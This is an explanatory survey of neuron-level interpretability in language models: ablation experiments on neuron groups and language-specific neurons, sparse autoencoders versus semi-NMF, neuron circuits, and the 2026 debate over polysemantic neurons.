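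In Qwen2.5-3B, masking ten networks reduced the scores on five of seven tasks to exactly zero and the other two to below 0.02. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers rather than lost a particular skill, since guessing would still get about half the film reviews right. Liu and colleagues also describe a severe loss of coherent text.

The random control doesn't match the networks in activation strength, so it doesn't explain why they matter so much. A few units in a language model can have much larger values than the rest, and a random sample may contain few or none of them. If the networks contain such units, masking any equally strong units might do similar damage. The results tables include no random control for Qwen2.5-3B or a third model, ChatGLM3-6B.

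In the opposite experiment, they kept the units in the networks and masked all others. More networks usually meant more units and better results. On AG News, GPT-2 scored:

| Units kept | Share of all units | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 86 | 1% | 0.68 |
| 394 | 4% | 0.70 |
| 830 | 9% | 0.85 |
| 1,281 | 14% | 0.86 |
| 1,606 | 17% | 0.86 |

The researchers conclude that about 10% of the units are enough for acceptable performance. That fits the AG News results, but GPT-2 needed 34–40% of the units to get its best scores at judging whether a sentence answers a question. The researchers also report no results for random sets of the same size, so we can't tell whether the choice of units mattered.

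Some of the scores provide little information about the networks. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, Qwen2.5-3B scored exactly 0.6913 both with no units masked and with anywhere from 6,349 to 10,602 units kept. ChatGLM3-6B also scored exactly 0.6913 with four different numbers of units. These identical scores suggest that both models gave the same answer to every sentence.

Networks recurred strongly across texts in GPT-2 but not in the larger models. The researchers found ten template networks in one set of texts, then looked for similar ones in 100 further texts, counting an overlap above 0.2 as a match. Two networks of 30 units each need only 11 units in common to match, but random networks of that size would rarely share even one.

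In GPT-2, the first template had 15 matches in news, 208 in Wikipedia, 142 in mathematics and 140 in code. In Qwen2.5-3B, one template had 55 to 73 matches in each type of text, but most had few or none. In ChatGLM3-6B, no template had more than eight. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models spread their computation across more networks, and that ten networks per text are therefore too few to include them all.

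These experiments test performance on whole tasks. A network could be essential for sorting news articles without being related to any particular type of token, so the results don't show that there are groups of neurons that produce numbers or commas.

### Neurons for whole languages

Research on language-specific neurons comes closer to the tests required for a token category. Here the category is a whole language, such as Vietnamese, and researchers can switch off its neurons and compare the damage to that language with the damage to others.

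Several results show that neurons can be active for a language without being necessary for it. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) set neurons in LLaMA2-7B to zero and tested reading comprehension in Vietnamese. Zeroing neurons chosen by how often they are active in each language changed accuracy from 37% to 38%. Zeroing neurons chosen by their contribution to the output reduced it to 22%, compared with 36% for a random set of the same size.

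Ablating the second set also lowered the score on an English test from 46% to 35%, so the set was not exclusive to Vietnamese. The method failed for Chinese, where ablating the selected neurons reduced the score by 1.6 percentage points, while ablating random neurons reduced it by 3.1 points.

*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) found a similar contrast for programming languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the neurons its own method selected for Python reduced performance at writing Python by 82.9%. Ablating the neurons selected by the older method, which is based on how often neurons are active, reduced it by only 7.7%.

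*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) has the best-matched control. The researchers looked for neurons whose activations in one language barely overlap with those in six others. They ablated a language's neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by replacing the neurons' activations with the average for the other languages. This raised the loss by 1.2 for the chosen language and by 0.006 for the others. An increase of 1.2 divides the typical probability of the correct token by 3.3.

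As a control, the researchers took the same number of random neurons from each layer and moved them by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the loss by 0.013 for both the chosen language and the others. The damage therefore depended on which neurons they changed, not on how far they moved them.

A search that requires every neuron to belong to a single category can miss neurons that two categories share. Ablating the neurons specific to Chinese raised the loss on Chinese Wikipedia text by just 0.01. But 232 neurons responded similarly to Chinese and Japanese and differently to the other five languages, and ablating these raised the loss by 1.24 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese.

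The researchers also used the neurons to make the model switch languages. They set the activations of the original language's neurons to their average in other languages, and those of the new language's neurons to their average in that language. When switching from English, changing the English neurons with negative average activations in English text produced the intended language 75% of the time, compared with 15% for those with positive averages. A method that treated negative activations as inactivity would have missed the more effective neurons.

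A convincing test should show a selective effect in both directions, because if ablating "Chinese neurons" hurts Chinese more than English, Chinese may simply be easier to damage. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested both directions in 17 models. Ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17, but ablating the English neurons clearly hurt English more than Chinese in only five. Combining the two results still gave a significant effect in every model, so the groups differed even in the models without a clear English result.

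### A test for Alammar's number and comma factors

Neither Alammar's article nor any of the studies above ablates the number or comma factor in DistilGPT2. The model is small enough for such a test to be cheap:

1. Factorise the activations for the counting text again to obtain the neurons' weights. Choose the 100 neurons with the largest weights in each factor, and repeat the test with larger groups.
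2. Prepare new text in which commas and numbers occur both together and apart.
3. Replace the chosen neurons' activations with their averages from text without numbers, leaving the first position unchanged. Repeat with zero and with resampled values.
4. Measure the probability of numbers, the probability of commas and the loss on other tokens.
5. Compare the results with those for 100 random groups, matched by layer and activation strength.

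A control for the whole comma factor is hard to find because most neurons outside it are probably hardly active in this text. Starting with 100 neurons avoids this problem.

The different contexts help distinguish a number factor that promotes numbers from one that responds to commas:

| If the factor mainly | Numbers after a comma | Words after a comma | Numbers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| promotes numbers | less likely | little change | less likely |
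| responds to commas | less likely | less likely | little change |

If tokens in all three contexts become less likely, the factor probably contains both kinds of neuron, and ablating one layer at a time may separate them.

The same text can be used to test the comma factor. If each factor has its own role, ablating the number factor should worsen the model's predictions of numbers more than its predictions of commas, and ablating the comma factor should do the opposite.

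Amplifying the number factor would test whether it can make the model more likely to output a number. After "She bought", the next token could be a number, but "a" and "the" are also likely. If the factor promotes numbers, setting its neurons to their average activations on the counting text should raise the total probability of numbers more than doing the same to matched random neurons. If the factor responds to commas instead, the model may predict tokens that often follow a comma, such as "and" or "but".

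## Choosing between neuron groups, single neurons and learned features

A researcher can ablate or amplify a single neuron in the same way as a group, and can do much the same with a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The best unit for studying a type of token depends partly on how often one neuron has several unrelated functions. Several studies from 2026 suggest that this is much rarer than many interpretability researchers had come to think.

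### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand, because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. But some neurons in the same network's early layers clearly detect curves, according to an article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for interpretability research.

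Single neurons looked harder to explain in language models. In 2023, a project at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to the blog post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping combinations. In this invented example, four neurons represent six concepts, and each concept activates two neurons:

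| Neuron | Numbers | Commas | Weekdays | Names | Brackets | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every neuron responds to three unrelated concepts, but each pair of active neurons identifies exactly one. In a layer of 3,072 neurons, pairs alone could represent 4.7 million concepts. The activations become ambiguous when several concepts are present at once. For example, numbers and colours together activate all four neurons, and so do commas and brackets. Superposition therefore works only if few of the concepts are present at any one position.

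This would be a serious problem for grouping neurons by token type. Neuron 1 would belong in several clusters, like N5 in the six-neuron example. Switching off neurons 1 and 2 to test the number group would also remove half the activity for four other concepts.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to undo this overlap by describing a vector x recorded from the model, such as one layer's neuron activations or the residual stream, with a few active features:

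f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x ≈ b + Σ fⱼ dⱼ

Here fⱼ is the strength of feature j and dⱼ is its direction. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions so that the sum is close to x while most strengths are zero.

For the four neurons above, an SAE could learn the six columns of the table as its directions. To calculate the strength of the numbers feature, it could add the activations of neurons 1 and 2, subtract 1 and replace negative results with zero. This gives 1 for numbers and 0 for the other five concepts. If numbers and colours are both present, the same kind of calculation makes all six features active, so the SAE also depends on concepts being rare.

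The second formula resembles semi-NMF, but an SAE calculates the strengths for new text directly with the first formula, whereas semi-NMF has to fit them. An SAE also usually has many more features than x has entries.

This makes SAEs large. Llama Scope, a published set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, includes versions with 32,768 features per layer, eight times as many as there are numbers in the vector. Such an SAE has about 268 million weights, compared with 176 million in the MLP layer whose output it describes. Unless someone has published SAEs for the model, the researcher has to train one for each layer of interest.

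*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists further drawbacks of SAEs. An SAE reproduces x only approximately, and the part it misses has no interpretation. Its features can also split, so a larger SAE might have separate features for years and prices where a smaller one has a single feature for numbers. In a related problem called absorption, a general feature stays inactive on tokens that a narrower one covers. For example, a number feature might not activate on "1837" because a year feature covers it, so switching off the number feature would not change how the model handles years.

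An SAE feature also doesn't identify the few neurons that matter most for a type of token. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda note in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that SAE features are typically combinations of a very large number of neurons. An experimenter can still remove a feature by subtracting fⱼdⱼ from x.

### Semi-NMF groups compared with SAEs

Shafran and colleagues compared their groups with published SAEs trained on the output of MLP layers, and with smaller SAEs that they trained on the same neuron activations as semi-NMF. The smaller SAEs had as many features as semi-NMF had groups.

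One test measured how well a group or feature detects its concept. GPT-4o-mini described each group from the text where it was most active, for example as 'the word "resonate"' or "historical documentation". The researchers then generated five sentences that matched the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, they took the highest cosine similarity between the group's weights and the neuron activations at any token. The score is

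S = log(average for matching sentences / average for neutral sentences).

Averages of 0.4 and 0.2 give a score of 0.69, and equal averages give zero. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, more than 75% of the semi-NMF groups had positive scores. The groups did about as well as the published SAEs or better, and better than the SAEs trained on the same data. Results for GPT-2 Small followed a similar pattern. However, a positive score requires only a small difference, such as averages of 0.21 and 0.20.

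The other test measured steering, which means amplifying a group or feature to push the model's text towards its concept. This test covered the Llama and Gemma models and added a supervised method, difference-in-means, which subtracts the average vector of 72 neutral sentences from the average vector of 72 sentences about a concept.

For each group, the model generated eight continuations of "I think that" at each of seven strengths in both directions, 112 in total. GPT-4o-mini scored them from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency. The researchers combined the two scores with the harmonic mean, which penalises a low score on either. A concept score of 2 and a fluency score of 0.5 give 0.8, rather than the ordinary average of 1.25. For each group, they kept the result from the best strength and direction.

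Semi-NMF had better steering scores than both kinds of SAE in every layer tested, and often matched or exceeded difference-in-means. In early layers, steering often made the generated text express the concept strongly but damaged its fluency. Shafran and colleagues attribute the weaker results of difference-in-means to unrelated concepts in the example sentences. If most of the sentences used to find a number direction were about prices, for instance, the direction would also represent money.

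The comparison favours semi-NMF in some ways. The researchers used 100 semi-NMF groups for steering, but drew 100 features at random from published SAEs with many thousands. A hundred groups fitted to a small collection of text probably cover its main themes, whereas a random draw from a large SAE may include many rare or narrow features. The SAEs trained on the same data avoid this mismatch, but researchers normally train SAEs on far more text. Shafran and colleagues also leave open whether the method would work with thousands of groups, since they tested at most 400.

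The scores also depend on a language model's judgment. The researchers compared its scores with human scores on 50 examples and found a rank correlation of 0.8. This supports the overall ranking of the methods more than small differences between them.

The results are encouraging for someone who has a modest amount of text and wants to study a few token types. But they cover words, actions and topics together, with no separate score for token types. The weekday experiment is more direct evidence that semi-NMF can find neurons for particular tokens.

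### Circuits made of single neurons

Arora and colleagues tested whether single neurons, without learned features, are good enough for finding circuits, the sets of units responsible for a particular behaviour. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. For example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the neurons by influence and 40 further pairs for testing. They then replaced the activations of all neurons outside the circuit with averages and measured m, the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. A circuit's faithfulness is

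F = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

where "nothing" means that every neuron has its average activation. A perfect circuit scores 1. Completeness uses the same formula after replacing the circuit's own neurons instead, and ideally equals 0. If m is normally 4, falls to 0 with nothing kept, and is 3.8 with only the circuit kept, faithfulness is 0.95.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than SAE features partly because they treated the numbers in the MLP layer's output vector as neurons. Using the MLP's hidden neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

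The rest of the gap came from the method for estimating influence. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages a gradient over several steps between the two sentences in a pair. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which treats parts of the model's nonlinear operations as constants and needs one gradient calculation instead of ten. They ran the final tests on the unmodified model.

With RelP, circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of SAE features trained on MLP outputs. Roughly 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb form, and about 200 gave near-perfect scores. That is 0.04% of the model's 458,752 neurons. (The researchers count a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons may be even lower.)

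This result is especially relevant because singular and plural verb forms are types of token. However, m compares only two forms of the same verb. A neuron that raises the logits of "is" and "are" equally has no effect on m, even if it makes the model much more likely to write a verb. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between singular and plural, but other neurons may make it produce a verb at all.

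A circuit of 100 neurons is a kind of group, but its members need not be active together or do the same thing. In a second task, Arora and colleagues had the model name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons within the circuit corresponded to steps such as getting from the city to its state, and changing their activations changed the answer. So grouping neurons can be useful even after a search that ranks them individually.

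### The dispute over single neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped discover the early examples and started the 2023 project at OpenAI. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles", and estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

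Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's function branches out during training. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it responded to unrelated things. On this view, the neuron for cat faces and car fronts detects a V shape they share.

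Some neurons looked polysemantic because the tools analyzed only the text before a token. For example, many of the seemingly unrelated activations of a neuron for the *Titanic* occurred where "boat" came next. The same confusion between the token read and the token produced affects neuron groups.

The older model, GPT-2 XL, also looks more interpretable than before. According to the Hindustan Times, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. The sampling margin of error is about four percentage points, but the figure depends much more on how "one main meaning" is defined.

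Neither the 70% nor the 90% is directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023. The blogger thezvi makes this point about the 90% in *I Can See Everything*. To count towards the 1.7%, a neuron needed a short explanation that captured more than half of the variance in its activation. A neuron can have a clear function when strongly active and still fail this test, because its many weaker activations are hard to predict. The 90% also comes from a different model.

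IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but thinks it defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and considers several of its examples still polysemantic. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations are included. Nanda also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture, since its role may change in combination with other neurons.

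*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by Cammarata's group, reduces some of this uncertainty by testing neurons' effects as well as their descriptions. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, which suggests that a neuron's strongest activations are a reasonable guide to most of its influence. The researchers also traced which other neurons drove each neuron and which used its output. They found that most neurons had one type of function, or one that was far more important than the rest.

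Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, a judge model distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because a description such as "numbers" could pass even if the neuron responded only to years. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such predictions could have repaired. They still found some neurons that were genuinely polysemantic, and one neuron for "Colorado" had a rare second function for "Tornado".

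The choice of text may also affect these results. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one reason to study a model's inner workings is to anticipate its behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron that has one function in ordinary text may have another in text that nobody thought to include.

### One output for several inputs

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

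In one example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its activation is negative in both cases, so it adds the reverse of its write vector. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

This neuron is polysemantic by the older standard, because its inputs are unrelated, but not by Shone and Dunlap's, because it contributes the same thing each time. Their 1% figure therefore doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one type of text, and it isn't directly comparable with Cammarata's 90%.

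The finding does not necessarily conflict with *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, which split individual write vectors into several sets of tokens. Different sets of tokens can still be related, and the two studies used different tools to interpret the vectors.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. This makes it easier to put neurons from several layers in the same group. But they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so even neurons with clear individual meanings often work together.

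An argument in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) may reconcile the two sides. Linsefors expects concepts to overlap in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, because the stream needs more compression and overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. In DistilGPT2, 18,432 neurons write to a stream of 768 numbers, so their write vectors can't all be at right angles. Two neurons with separate functions may therefore affect some of the same logits. Linsefors presents the argument as a current belief about typical models near full capacity.

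### Choosing a unit for a type of token

If superposition is common among MLP neurons, factors or SAE features are safer than clusters. If Cammarata is right, a researcher can instead label most neurons individually and check whether each belongs in its group. Heavy overlap between factors, such as Alammar's factors for numbers and commas, would then need an explanation other than superposition, and some of the shared neurons might track lists in general.

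Groups would still be needed even if neurons were cleaner. Cammarata trained image networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. If language models follow the same pattern, a large model may have different neurons for years, prices and numbered lists, so only a group would cover numbers as a whole. DistilGPT2 may have broader neurons, but none of the estimates from late 2026 covers it.

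Nanda's objection is a reason to be cautious about labels. A group's neurons may all be strongly active on numbers and still do something else at lower activations or in combination with other neurons. The researcher should therefore include tokens on which the neurons are moderately active when checking the label.

Shone and Dunlap's results suggest grouping neurons by output if the aim is to explain which tokens the model produces. Clustering by activation could put the "John" neuron with computer security neurons in one text and with Bible neurons in another. Clustering by output would put it with other neurons that promote "John" in both texts.

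Single neurons can also be useful for controlling models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons for safety-related concepts and found that the neurons' write vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

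The best starting point therefore depends on the task:

| Task | Unit to try first |
|---|---|
| Make one token more or less likely, such as " an" | single neurons with a strong effect on that token |
| Find neurons that help produce a broad category, such as numbers | a neuron group, with each member's effect checked |
| Explain a choice between two forms, such as "is" and "are" | a circuit of neurons ranked by influence |
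| Search for many unknown concepts in a model with published SAEs | SAE features |
| Detect a known category with many labelled examples | a trained classifier |

A researcher can also test whether a group is larger than necessary. For the 100 neurons with the largest weights in DistilGPT2's number factor, the researcher would ablate each neuron alone, then ablate the other 99 while keeping that one. If a few neurons preserve most of the effect by themselves, they are probably a better unit than the full group. If no single neuron preserves much of the effect but all 100 together do, the group is the right unit for studying how the model produces numbers.
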